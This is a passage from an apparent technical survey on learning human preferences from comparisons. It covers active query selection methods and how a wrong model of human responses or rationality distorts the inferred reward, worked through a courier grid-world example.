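Suppose the coin is worth 2 or 8 and the pothole penalty is 6 or 12, which gives four equally likely reward functions. Plan X goes straight to the destination and is best for the two in which the coin is worth 2. Plan Y fetches the coin first and is best for the other two. The size of the penalty makes no difference, because the courier avoids the pothole either way. For simplicity, a plan is worth 1 if it is the right one for the user and 0 otherwise. Before any comparison query, either plan is worth 0.5 on average.

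A question that reveals the pothole's penalty rules out two of the four reward functions, so its answer gives one bit of information. But X is better under one of the remaining two and Y is better under the other, so each plan still has an expected value of 0.5. A question that reveals the coin's value also gives one bit, but it raises the expected value of the chosen plan from 0.5 to 1.

### What an answer is worth

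Zhang and colleagues score a question q by its expected posterior utility (EPU). This is the value of the best plan after each possible answer, averaged over the answers:

EPU(q) = Σ P(answer) × (value of the best plan given that answer)

The value of information is the EPU minus the value of the best plan without asking. In the earlier example, where only the coin's value was in doubt, the best plan without asking was the coin route, worth 7 points on average. The table shows what the learner gains by asking the user to compare the straight route with the coin route.

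| How often the user picks the better route | Bits about the coin | EPU | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.53 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 times in 10 | 0.03 | 7.0 | 0 |

In the last row, the plan changes only after two answers in favour of the straight route. A pair of these questions is worth 0.04 points, but a learner that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first.

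When the options are themselves plans, there is a second score, the expected utility of selection (EUS). It assumes that the learner simply carries out the plan the user picks:

EUS(q) = Σ P(user picks π) × (value of π given that the user picked it)

For a user who never errs, the comparison in the table scores 8 on both measures. If both routes included two pointless extra steps, the learner would learn just as much from the answer, so the EPU would still be 8, but the EUS would fall to 6 because the learner would have to follow a wasteful route. EUS is easier to maximise, since the learner doesn't have to plan again for every possible answer. Zhang and colleagues rely on a theorem by Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) that the set of plans with the highest EUS also has the highest EPU.

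### Asking where plausible policies disagree

Wilson and colleagues tackled the problem five years earlier without calculating the value of any plan. Their learner maintains a probability distribution over the user's possible policies, and they proposed two ways to choose questions whose answers would change that distribution.

In query by disagreement, the learner draws a starting state from a distribution that the designer supplies and two policies from its current belief. It estimates how far apart the trajectories of the two policies would be on average. If the distance exceeds a threshold t, it shows the user one trajectory from each policy. Otherwise it tries another state and another pair, and after a set number of attempts it uses the pair that disagreed most. The threshold comes from the response model:

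Φ(t/σ) = 0.95

If one of the two policies is the user's own and nothing is random, the user will then pick its trajectory at least 95 per cent of the time. With σ = 1, the value in their experiments, t is about 1.6. Segments A and B are 6 apart on the courier's map, so they easily qualify. With the σ of 4 used in earlier examples, t is 6.6, so the learner would look for a pair that is further apart.

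In the second method, expected belief change, the learner generates a set of candidate questions and works out how much each answer would shift its belief:

score = Σ P(answer) × ∫ |belief after the answer − belief now| dθ

In the coin example, the score is 0.8 for a user who is right nine times in ten and 0.2 for one who is right six times in ten. This method takes about ten times as long to compute as query by disagreement.

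They tested both methods with a simulated user on four standard control tasks, and the results depended heavily on the task. In mountain car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, the learner needed more than 500 random questions to match its performance with 50 chosen by expected belief change. Choosing questions this way instead of at random also helped a lot in balancing a pole on a cart. Random policies in these tasks often behave almost identically, so many random questions compared two trajectories that were hard to tell apart.

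Careful selection made little difference in the other two tasks. In acrobot, a swinging robot with two links, 25 random questions were enough to find the target policy. For the bicycle, the researchers had already limited the starting states to nearly balanced ones, where a bad policy is soon easy to recognize. Choosing where the trajectories start can therefore be part of choosing a good question. Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement on every task except the bicycle.

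### Offering a choice between plans

A belief about policies is at least about what the robot should do. When the belief is about rewards, the pothole question and the coin question get the same score for expected belief change. Zhang and colleagues aimed to avoid this for a robot that can ask only one question, with k possible answers.

They first show that the robot need only consider questions that offer k plans. Suppose the best question of any kind has k possible answers. The robot would follow some plan after hearing each answer. If it instead shows the user those k plans and asks which is best, the user picks the one that serves their true reward best, so the result is at least as good. This argument assumes that the user can compare whole plans without mistakes.

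There are far too many policies to try every set of k, so the robot builds the question one plan at a time. It starts with the best plan under its current belief, then adds the plan π that maximises

Σ P(r) × max( value of π under r − best value already on offer under r, 0 )

where the sum runs over the candidate reward functions r. For the courier, the first plan is the coin route. The straight route beats it by 2 points if the coin is worth 2 and doesn't beat it if the coin is worth 8, so adding it raises the EUS by 1, from 7 to 8.

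Each step solves a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. There is one such variable for each candidate reward, and together they select a subset of the candidates. The robot then adds the plan that is best for the average reward of that subset. This avoids listing all policies, but in the worst case the computation grows very quickly with the number of candidate rewards.

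The resulting question has an EUS of at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ times the highest possible, which is 75 per cent for two options and 68 per cent for four. This guarantee applies to the total expected value, not to the gain from asking, so a question can meet it without gaining anything. For the courier, 75 per cent of the best EUS is 6 points, which is less than the 7 the courier can already expect without asking.

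The method did much better than this in practice. In a simulated grid, a robot collected rocks for an operator whose reward function was one of ten equally likely candidates. The greedy question was worth about as much as the best possible one and took far less time to find. It always beat the best of ten randomly sampled questions. It even beat the best of 50 when one candidate assigned a value of 5 to its rocks and the others assigned 1 to theirs, because random sampling rarely produced a plan that collected the few valuable rocks.

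### From plans to short trajectories

A policy covers every state, so people would struggle to compare two of them. The robot therefore looks for a question about short trajectories whose answer best predicts how the user would have answered the question about plans. It does this by minimising the conditional entropy

H( answer about the plans | answer about the trajectories )

which is the uncertainty about the first answer that remains after hearing the second. Zhang and colleagues call this query projection. To keep the calculation manageable, the robot considers only trajectories from plans that are optimal for a single candidate reward. A plan that is best for an average of several rewards may not look like anything a particular user would want.

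The prediction depends on the response model. A user who follows the similarity-based model without mistakes picks segment B over C only if the coin is worth 8, so the answer gives the same information as comparing the coin route with the straight route. A user who adds up the reward inside each segment picks B whatever the coin is worth, so the answer gives no information about the coin's value.

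In the rock grid, projection beat both of Wilson and colleagues' methods when the robot could offer only two trajectories, whether there were five or ten candidate rewards. The gap was wider when some candidates had more at stake than others, since projection takes the stakes into account. The gap shrank as the number of options approached the number of candidates. With eight options and ten candidates, almost any question reveals a lot, and it is hard to find eight trajectories from one starting point that are as informative as eight plans.

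The driving test shows that comparing the trajectories furthest apart isn't always useful. Of the robot's five candidate drivers, some wanted to avoid other cars, one wanted to hit them, and others also had a favourite lane. Query by disagreement compared the trajectories furthest to the left and right, which didn't show whether the driver wanted a collision. Projection selected a comparison that made this distinction, and it did as well as the greedy question about plans. Expected belief change did worse with two options but caught up when the robot could offer more.

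The advantage also shrank when the robot could ask many questions in a row. If each question rules out half of the remaining candidates, the robot finds the right one among |R| candidates after about log₂|R| answers. Choosing questions by expected belief change comes close to this.

Another option is to make policies easier to compare. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) summarise a policy as a few trajectories with probabilities. For example, a drive to the airport might take 40 minutes nine times in ten and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. With m objectives, at most m + 1 trajectories can match the policy's expected total on every objective. The number of questions the learner needs grows only slightly faster than m.

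This method depends on users comparing averages. The drive takes 54 minutes on average, so a user who cares only about time should prefer it to the subway. Someone with a flight to catch might well choose the subway anyway, and the learner would then infer that they care about something other than time.

### Information gain and volume removal

Most later work aims at the reward weights. Sadigh and colleagues used a rule called volume removal. After each answer, the learner multiplies its belief in each set of weights by the probability of that answer. Before it rescales the result, the total has fallen from 1 to P(answer), and the learner asks the question that it expects to remove the most:

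expected volume removed = Σ P(answer) × (1 − P(answer))

This is highest, at 0.5, when both answers are equally likely. The rule makes sense if the user never errs. With a user who does, equal odds may only mean that the user can't tell the options apart. Two copies of the straight route remove a volume of 0.5, as much as any other pair. Wilde and colleagues recount that later researchers demonstrated a case where volume removal fails and replaced it with information gain:

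information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the user's weights were known. For two copies of the same route, both terms are one bit, so the gain is zero. Subtracting the second term also favours questions that users can answer reliably.

Both terms come from the response model. The next table shows the information gain, in bits, from three questions about whether the coin is worth 2 or 8.

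| Question | Similarity-based response (standard deviation 4) | Partial return (β = 1) | Regret (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| B or C? | 0.37 | less than 0.001 | 0.001 |
| A or C? | 0.11 | 0 | 0.01 |

A learner that assumes similarity would consider B or C a fairly good question. Under the other two models, the answer gives no information, because the user avoids the pothole whatever the coin is worth. A learner that assumes partial return should show complete routes instead of any of these segments, since comparing the straight route with a coin route would give it 0.66 bits.

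The response model also affects how different the options should be. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) use the ideal point model described earlier, under which the learner favours pairs that are far apart if the noise in the user's judgement is constant. They argue that people also find it hard to compare very different items, so they let the noise in each perceived squared distance grow with that distance.

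Suppose two items lie on a line, equally far from the learner's best guess on either side, and the user's ideal is 1 unit from that guess. With constant noise, the user might pick the item nearer the ideal 55 per cent of the time if each item is 0.1 units from the guess, 88 per cent at 1 unit and almost always at 10. With growing noise set to give the same 88 per cent at 1 unit, the user would pick it 63 per cent of the time at both 0.1 and 10. With growing noise, the best question therefore compares items a moderate distance apart. Their midpoint is the learner's best guess, which makes both answers equally likely, and they differ in the direction where the learner is least certain.

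In simulations, this learner located the user's ideal point faster than one that asked random questions. The experiments did not test whether people's judgement becomes noisier in this way.

### Asking only what changes behaviour

Wilde and colleagues object that information gain can waste questions on differences between weights that lead to the same path. Their learner considers pairs of possible weights w₁ and w₂, with best paths P₁ and P₂, and shows the user the two paths for which a mix-up would cost most. The score of a pair is

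P(w₁) × P(w₂) × (loss from following P₂ if w₁ is true + loss from following P₁ if w₂ is true)

They call this loss regret, but it measures the loss from planning with the wrong weights and is unrelated to how the user judges a segment. They express it as a ratio, though a difference in points works equally well for the courier. If the learner confuses a coin worth 2 points with one worth 8, the two losses are 2 and 4 points. If it confuses a pothole penalty of 6 points with one of 12, it loses nothing, so it never asks about the pothole.

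This score suits the fixed error rate they assume. Suppose the coin is worth either 3.9 or 4.1, so that the two routes differ by only 0.1 points. With a fixed error rate of 10 per cent, comparing the routes would seem to provide 0.53 bits, as much as if the coin were worth 2 or 8. With Boltzmann choice and β = 1, it would provide about 0.002 bits. The maximum-regret learner gives this question a low score under either model, because taking the wrong route would lose only 0.1 points.

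They compared the maximum-regret method with information gain over ten questions in three simulated tasks, with 200 simulated users in each. In a driving task with four features, information gain learned more accurate weights, but both methods found equally good paths. In a version with more features, the maximum-regret method had almost no error in its path after eight questions. With information gain, the error was still typically about 5 per cent after ten questions, and it reached 20 per cent in some runs.

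In the third task, a mobile robot had to learn 19 weights, most of them for areas that the user wanted it to visit or avoid. Both learners estimated the weights badly, but the maximum-regret learner found the best path in nearly every run after five questions. Its questions were easier to answer in the first task, where the simulated user answered them correctly with probability 0.94 on average, compared with 0.84 for the information-gain learner's questions.

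A learner that aims only to find a good path for the current task may learn little about other tasks. In the first driving task, the quality of the learned path was a strong predictor of how well the robot would drive in new traffic (a correlation of 0.92), while the accuracy of the weights was a poor one (0.28). But for the mobile robot, neither measure predicted how well it would do on a trip between different places, because the first trip gave no information about areas it didn't pass near. The method also needs a planner that can find the best path for any set of weights.

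Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide which differences matter. The designer supplies a function f that measures how well two reward functions agree, and the learner picks the question that maximises

Σ P(answer) × E[ f(w, w′) ]

where w and w′ are independent draws from the belief after that answer. Suppose f is 1 if two reward functions recommend the same plan and 0 otherwise. With the four reward functions at the start of this section, the expected agreement is 0.5 before any question. The pothole question leaves it there, and the coin question raises it to 1. If f is instead the logarithm of the learner's belief in w, the method reduces to ordinary information gain.

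The designer can also measure agreement on future tasks. If roadworks are about to close every route that avoids a pothole, the question about potholes becomes worth asking, because how much the user minds them will matter. Ellis and colleagues tested this in three settings where the learner asked questions in one domain and used the answers in another. In one, it learned where to hold a spoon by asking about one model of robot arm and then had to feed a patient with a different model. In another, it learned about good writing from comments on a pet health forum and applied this to a philosophy forum.

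Their method beat information gain in all three, by up to 85 per cent. On the writing task, however, a learner built to predict users' answers eventually also ranked texts better than one built to match the ranking. The users were again simulated, with β set so that about 95 per cent of their answers were right.

### Letting the belief choose the question

All the methods so far except query by disagreement score many possible questions before asking one. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that doesn't score questions. It draws two reward functions from its belief, each with a guess about how the world works. It computes the best policy for each draw, runs both policies and asks the user which trajectory is better. The method aims for the best possible final policy, however badly the robot behaves while learning.

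With the four reward functions above, the two draws differ on the coin's value half the time, and the user then compares the straight route with a coin route. The rest of the time both draws lead to the same plan, so the learner gains little from the question. The method never chooses a question to learn about the pothole. Once the learner is 90 per cent sure of the coin's value, the draws differ on it only 18 per cent of the time, and the method has no rule for finding a better question.

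The response model has two parameters for the rater's competence: β describes how consistently the rater answers, and λ describes how well the rater knows what is good. The rater's weights are the true weights plus a normal error with standard deviation 1/λ, and they stay the same throughout. A rater with a high β and a low λ is consistent but wrong, so asking more questions only gives the learner a more precise estimate of the rater's mistaken weights.

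Agnihotri and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward the final policy loses. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about four times as many questions. The part that depends on the rater's competence looks unreliable, because the formula for the rater's error rate gives a lower rate to raters who know less.

The learner can't draw from its belief exactly, so it approximates a draw by randomly leaving out some of the answers, randomly shifting the prior and then refitting the reward. It keeps each earlier comparison with probability 0.6 and each new one with probability 0.75. In two small simulated tasks with 1,000 earlier comparisons, this learner lost less reward than two rival methods. But one of the rivals couldn't use the earlier comparisons, and each result averages only five runs.

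### Designing the map as well as the question

Villin and colleagues' learner chooses the environments in which it asks for demonstrations, and a learner can also choose the environments for its comparisons. On the usual map, a user who never errs shows only whether the coin is worth more than 4. If the learner could ask about a hypothetical map with the coin at (1,2), the detour would take two extra steps, and the same kind of question would show whether the coin is worth more than 2.

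*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) searches for such environments automatically. The learner draws many sets of weights from its belief, keeps the ones that differ most and computes the best trajectory for each. It then picks the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain under Boltzmann choice. An outer search repeats this in different environments and keeps the most informative one. To avoid trying every environment, it fits a statistical model that predicts how informative an untried one would be.

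They tested the method with ten simulated users in each of three tasks. The table shows the final correlation between the true and learned rewards.

| Task | What the learner could change | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | Wind power | 0.998 |
| Carrying coffee over a table | Positions of the objects | 0.979 |
| Delivery through streets | Surface of each road | 0.906 |

The correlation passed 0.95 after 4 questions in the landing task and 10 in the table task. A method that built its questions around the learner's average belief levelled off at about 0.6. Removing either the designed environments or the varied trajectories made learning slower or less accurate. Choosing environments at random was also worse, except in the delivery task. Random trajectories in random environments did about as well there, partly because they didn't have to reach the destination and so covered more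 kinds of road.

Such trajectories are harder for people to judge. In a study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each method. The median correlation in the delivery task was 0.78 with designed environments and 0.57 with random trajectories in random environments. In the table task the medians were 0.97 and 0.75, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants also found the designed questions easier to answer, rating them 6 out of 7 compared with 4.5.

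The researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the robot off asphalt, because measuring accuracy required knowing the true reward. The study therefore shows that people can convey an assigned preference through six well-chosen questions. It didn't test how well the method works when people answer from their own preferences, which may be less definite and may not fit a weighted sum of the listed features.

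## What happens when the assumed response model is wrong

A learner uses its response model first to choose a question and then to interpret the answer. Earlier simulations showed what can happen when the model is wrong about the user's choice set or ignores near-copies. The courier's three segments show what happens when the model is wrong about how the user judges a segment.

Suppose the user wants the courier to go north and picks A over B. The learner knows every reward except the coin's, which it considers equally likely to be 2 (the true value) or 0. If it assumes partial return with β = 1, it expects the user to pick A with probability 0.12 if the coin is worth 2 and 0.5 if it is worthless. After seeing the user pick A, the probability it assigns to the coin being worthless rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.12), or 81 per cent. If it assumes regret instead, B gives up 2 points when the coin is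 worth 2 and 4 when it is worthless, so the probabilities of picking A are 0.88 and 0.98. The probability that the coin is worthless then rises only to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.88), or 53 per cent.

Assuming that users choose by regret isn't always safer. A user who follows the similarity-based response picks C over B because C starts north. The learner now has the correct value for the coin but hasn't determined whether the pothole deducts 6 points or none. C's regret is 8 points if the pothole deducts 6, but only 2, the same as B's, if it deducts none.

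| The user picks | The learner assumes | Probability under the true reward | Probability under the false reward | Belief in the false reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | Partial return | 0.12 | 0.50 | 81% |
| A over B | Regret | 0.88 | 0.98 | 53% |
| C over B | Regret | 0.0025 | 0.50 | 99.5% |
| C over B | Partial return | 0.0003 | 0.12 | 99.7% |

A courier that thinks the pothole is harmless may drive into it, because four of the five shortest routes home from (1,0) go through it.

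More answers of the same kind make the error worse. Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of the answers, so the learner ends up with whichever reward best predicts how often the user gives each answer, even if none predicts it well. A user who answers by regret picks A over B 88 per cent of the time. The partial return learner predicts 12 per cent if the coin is worth 2 and 50 per cent if it is worthless, so the worthless coin fits better. After nine answers for A and one for B, it puts the odds at about 230,000 to 1 that the coin is worthless. From the same answers, the regret learner puts the odds at 2.5 to 1 that the coin is worth 2, because one answer for B would be unlikely if the coin were worthless. In the pothole case, five answers for C and one for B bring the odds to about 170 billion to 1 that the pothole is harmless.

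A designer could notice the problem by comparing the expected 50 per cent with the observed 88. But if the partial return learner can give the coin any value, it will learn a value of −2. That value predicts exactly 88 per cent, so the comparison won't reveal the problem.

### When small errors stay small

These are large errors in the response model. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct rewards when learning from demonstrations. They measured the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the user takes an action and the probability the model assigns to that action.

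A small error in the assumed response model can cause a large error in the learned reward. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, it is possible to construct a user who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state, but for whom the squared error in the learned reward is more than half of the largest possible squared error.

In a version of their example, a user picks numbers between 0 and 1, and the learner has to infer whether the user likes low or high ones. Suppose users who like low numbers are a billion times likelier than the model predicts to pick a number within an interval around 0.9 that is a trillionth wide. This quirk affects fewer than one in a thousand of their choices. But if the learner's only observation is such a user picking 0.9, it will infer that the user likes high numbers.

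Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since the user's quirk has to fall exactly on the observed data. Their second result rules it out by assuming that the log-probability of each action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, both for the real user and in the model. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Then

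expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

where c measures how strongly the log-probabilities curve, and the average is over the states the user visits. Halving the model's error halves the bound. The proof also assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, and the paper gives a simple navigation task in which the concavity assumption fails.

The researchers also bound the divergence for a user who has the wrong discount factor or is wrong about how the world works. Both bounds grow in proportion to the user's mistake, but they can be very loose. With four possible moves, rewards of up to 10, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is about 73, whereas the divergence between picking A 88 per cent of the time and picking it 12 per cent of the time is only 1.5.

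The experiments are more reassuring, because small differences between the user and the assumed model led to small errors in the learned reward in each case. In three grid worlds, simulated users underestimated how often they would slip or cared too much about nearby rewards. In a moon-landing game, they misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues then collected landings from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these people and used it to simulate the user. As they moved the learner's model of the user from near-optimal play towards this policy, the reward estimate improved steadily. The learner inferred only one number in these tests, such as the position of the landing pad, so the results are weak evidence about rewards with many unknowns.

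### Which mismatches are harmless

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) allow any reward function, assume unlimited demonstrations, and consider three response models. An optimal user takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann user chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ*), where Q* is the most reward the user can expect to collect after taking it. A maximum-entropy user maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly.

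| The learner assumes the user is | It learns the right optimal policies if the user really | It learns the right ranking of all policies if the user really |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Takes all the best actions and no others | No guarantee |
| Boltzmann | Takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Is Boltzmann, with any β |
| Maximum-entropy | Meets a condition with no simple description | Is maximum-entropy, with any weight on randomness |

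The optimality model assumes that the user always acts optimally, so it cannot account for even one mistake. If a user usually goes straight but once fetches the coin by mistake, the learner must infer that both routes are optimal and the coin is therefore worth exactly 4.

Learning with the Boltzmann model is much less sensitive to a wrong assumption about how the user responds. A user who takes the best move 90 per cent of the time and otherwise moves at random doesn't fit the model, but the learner still identifies the best moves. It may get the sizes of the rewards wrong, which could matter on another map.

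A learner that mistakes a maximum-entropy user for a Boltzmann user can infer the wrong preferences. Suppose a maximum-entropy user with β = 0.5 can take only the straight route, which returns 6, or one of the seven shortest coin routes that avoid the pothole, which return 4 each. Because there are seven coin routes, the user takes one of them 72 per cent of the time. A Boltzmann learner will conclude that fetching the coin is the better plan.

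A wrong β is harmless in the table because it only rescales the learned reward, and doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is better. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* why other response models should behave the same way. As the rewards shrink towards zero, any user whose behaviour changes smoothly with them acts more and more like someone indifferent to everything. If the size of the rewards didn't affect behaviour, every such user would have to act as if they were indifferent.

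The argument fails if part of the reward is fixed at its true value, because the learner can no longer rescale the whole reward. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and the user compares whole routes with β = 0.5, while the learner assumes β = 1. If the step penalty and the reward for arriving are fixed, the learner can adjust only the coin's value to account for the wrong β, and it estimates that value at 2.5. It still correctly goes straight from the usual start, but from (1,0) it now makes a detour for the coin, even though the added step penalties exceed the coin's true value.

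### Small errors in the discount factor

Skalse and Abate also proved that none of the three models guarantees the right optimal policies if the learner has the wrong discount factor or the wrong model of how actions affect the world. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), shows that even a nearly correct discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, as they had expected it would. It measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when the two rank all policies alike, to 1. For any error in the discount factor, however small, the distance between the true and learned rewards can be as large as 0.5.

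This is because large rewards can cancel out. Suppose a user gains 90 points for entering a certain street and loses 100 for leaving it one step later. If the user's discount factor is 0.9, these cancel, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, and the user ignores the street. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.89 might explain this by inferring a gain of 89 points and a loss of 100. At the user's real discount factor, those rewards make each visit worth −1 point. If the learner infers rewards a thousand times larger, they still cancel at 0.89, but each visit is worth −1,000 points at 0.9.

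The proof depends on rewards like these. Skalse and Abate note that ruling them out might avoid the problem, as long as this doesn't also rule out the true reward. A learner that is unsure only about the coin and the pothole can't make this mistake, which may be why the short-sighted users in Hong and colleagues' tests caused so little trouble.

They also prove that if a user's behaviour changes smoothly with the rewards, an arbitrarily small error in predicting that behaviour can lead the learner to infer an almost completely reversed reward. For example, two users may find all routes almost equally good, though one slightly prefers going north and the other south. Both move almost at random, so a learner can easily confuse them. The distance measure doesn't account for the strength of a preference, so this counts as a very large error, even though neither user would lose much from it.

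Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the squared distance between parameters. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close by that measure, while a reward and its double may be far apart. The criticism is fair, but the two teams also answer different questions. Skalse and Abate show what can go wrong for some reward function, while Hong and colleagues show what usually happens when the unknown part of the reward is small and well behaved.

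### Why overestimating β is worse

Limited data makes β matter more. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that assuming too high a β did more damage than assuming one that was too low. A high β makes the learner confident after every answer, including the mistaken ones. If the user picks an option that is worse by some gap, the probability that the learner gives this choice under the true reward is at most

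exp( −assumed β × gap )

so it falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

Suppose the coin is worth 8, the learner starts with even odds on 2 and 8, and the user compares the straight route with a coin route. A careless user with β = 0.1 picks the coin route only 60 per cent of the time. If the learner overestimates β as 1, it gives each mistake more weight than each correct answer, and after 100 typical answers it puts the odds at about 4 trillion to 1 in favour of the wrong value, 2. If the user has β = 1 and the learner underestimates it as 0.1, the learner still moves towards the right value, but more slowly, taking about 17 answers to reach odds of 100 to 1.

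A false reward can fit better than the true one even if the user never makes mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues state that this can't happen, whatever β the learner assumes, but their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. Suppose the coin is worth 2 and the user always picks the straight route. With β = 1, each of those choices has probability 0.88 under the true reward and 0.98 if the coin is worthless, so the false reward fits better. Inferring the false reward doesn't change the courier's plan from the usual start in this example, so the example doesn't undermine their advice to guess a low β when unsure.

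A learner can estimate β instead of assuming a value. Ghosal and colleagues gave simulated users four known reward functions, collected five responses for each, and chose the β that best fit them. In grid worlds, using this estimate worked almost as well as knowing the true β. When users made many mistakes, it worked much better than assuming β = 1.

It also helped with some users who weren't Boltzmann choosers, such as those who undervalued later rewards or judged a trip by its most intense moment. But it didn't help with users who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the user's exact bias. For some strong biases, every candidate reward explained the behaviour about equally well, so the learner couldn't identify the true one with any value of β.

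*Human irrationality* (2021) also finds that the wrong model does more harm than the bias. In random tasks and a driving task, always assuming Boltzmann choice worsened the learned rewards far more than changing the user's kind of irrationality did when the learner knew which kind it was. In one example, a user who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a small reward because a bigger one is too far away to notice. A Boltzmann learner infers that the small reward is worth almost as much as the big one.

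The value of β also affects which kind of feedback to ask for. Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when users make many mistakes, and less informative when they make few. They tested this with seven people who demonstrated routes using slippery controls and also answered comparison queries. Estimating β improved learning from the demonstrations but made no difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Estimating it was especially helpful when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. This evidence is preliminary because the study was small and all the participants were following assigned rewards.

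### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* offers an explanation for why systems that assume partial return often work well even if people answer by regret. Both response models apply the logistic function to a difference between two sums. Partial return adds up rewards, and regret adds up optimal advantages. If the answers come from regret, a learner that assumes partial return and fits a number to every step will learn the advantages and treat them as rewards.

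On the courier's map, the robot learns that going north from the start is worth 0, going east −2, and stepping from (0,1) into the pothole −8. These aren't the true rewards, but they lead to the right plan. If the best action in every state has a reward of 0, no route can total more than 0, and only routes made up of best actions reach it. The optimal policies are then the same as under the true rewards, whatever the discount factor. In tests, the robot learned faster with advantages than with the true rewards, because each step's advantage immediately shows whether the action was good.

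The learner in the first example did badly because it could adjust only the coin's value, so it changed that value to account for a bad step east. A neural network that scores each step can change the score of that step instead. This flexibility may help explain why the usual method has succeeded with large networks despite its doubtful assumption about people.

The method can fail when the learned numbers are all too high or too low by the same amount. This constant-shift problem arises because comparing segments of equal length doesn't fix the value of the best action in each state at exactly 0. If every step comes out 1.1 points too high, a step north from the start is worth 1.1 and the step back is worth −0.9. The courier then gains 0.2 points per round trip, so it can collect more by walking back and forth forever than by delivering the parcel. If every step comes out too low, the courier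 will try to end the trip even in a task where continuing would be better.

The researchers predicted whether the robot would finish by looking at the best loop, meaning the segment that returns to its starting state with the highest total. They expected the robot never to finish if that total was positive and always to finish if it was negative. They compared this use of the advantages with taking the highest-scoring action in each state. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on 90 small maps, and the prediction was right in 73 of those 75.

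One remedy is to include segments that continue after a trip ends, with the courier staying put and collecting nothing. This moved the highest value in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem and needs no further planning. But the learned advantages, like a learned policy, are little help if the destination moves.

This account also helps explain a common practice in training chatbots. Designers fit a score, which they call a reward, to people's comparisons of responses, then have the system maximise it one response at a time, ignoring the rest of the conversation. This is the right thing to do if the score is an advantage, but odd if it is a reward, since rewards are supposed to add up over the conversation.

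### Wrong beliefs about what the user can see

So far the learner has known what happened in each segment. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) considers a learner that can't observe the state directly, such as a chatbot that sees a user's words but not their goals. The learner estimates the hidden state with Bayes' rule, using a model of the world that it also had to learn.

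Suppose the coin is at (2,0), but the learner assigns that only a 50 per cent probability and so credits segment B with half a coin. If a user who adds up rewards picks B over A 88 per cent of the time, the learner attributes B's 2-point lead to half a coin and values a whole coin at 4 points.

Zolnouri and Cayci bound the error in the learned reward by a sum of three terms. The first comes from the limited number of answers and shrinks as the learner collects more. The second comes from wrong beliefs about the hidden states, and more answers don't reduce it. The third comes from a penalty that keeps the calculation stable when the comparisons provide little information about some feature.

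Errors in the beliefs can build up, since each new belief depends on the previous one. The paper proves that if the model adds an error of at most e at each step, the expected error after t steps is at most

e × (1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α), with α = (1 − κP)(4 − 3κΦ)

provided that α is below 1. Here κP measures how much the possible next states overlap when the same action is taken in two different states, and κΦ measures how much the observations overlap. If κP is 0.8 and κΦ is 0.5, then α is 0.5 and the error never exceeds 2e.

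This condition requires the influence of past states to fade quickly. The courier's map doesn't meet it, because moving north from two different cells usually leads to two different cells. κP is then 0 and α is at least 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The paper describes the condition as sufficient, so a learner might still do well without it. The paper's experiments use only simulated data.

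### Can the learner work out the response model?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a learner can't infer both the response model and the reward from behaviour alone. It describes a person as a reward function combined with a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. Any reward function can explain any behaviour if paired with the right planner.

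A user who always takes the straight route may want the parcel delivered and plan well, may want it not delivered and always choose the worst plan for that goal, or may have no preferences and go north whatever happens. Watching this user on more maps won't help, because each explanation can be extended to fit whatever they do there. So whatever the learner does, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

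The usual response to such a problem is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They show that three useless explanations are always among the simplest:

- The user wants nothing, and the planner always produces the observed behaviour.
- The user gets a reward for each action they actually take, and greedily maximises it.
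- The user gets a penalty for each action they actually take, and greedily seeks penalties.

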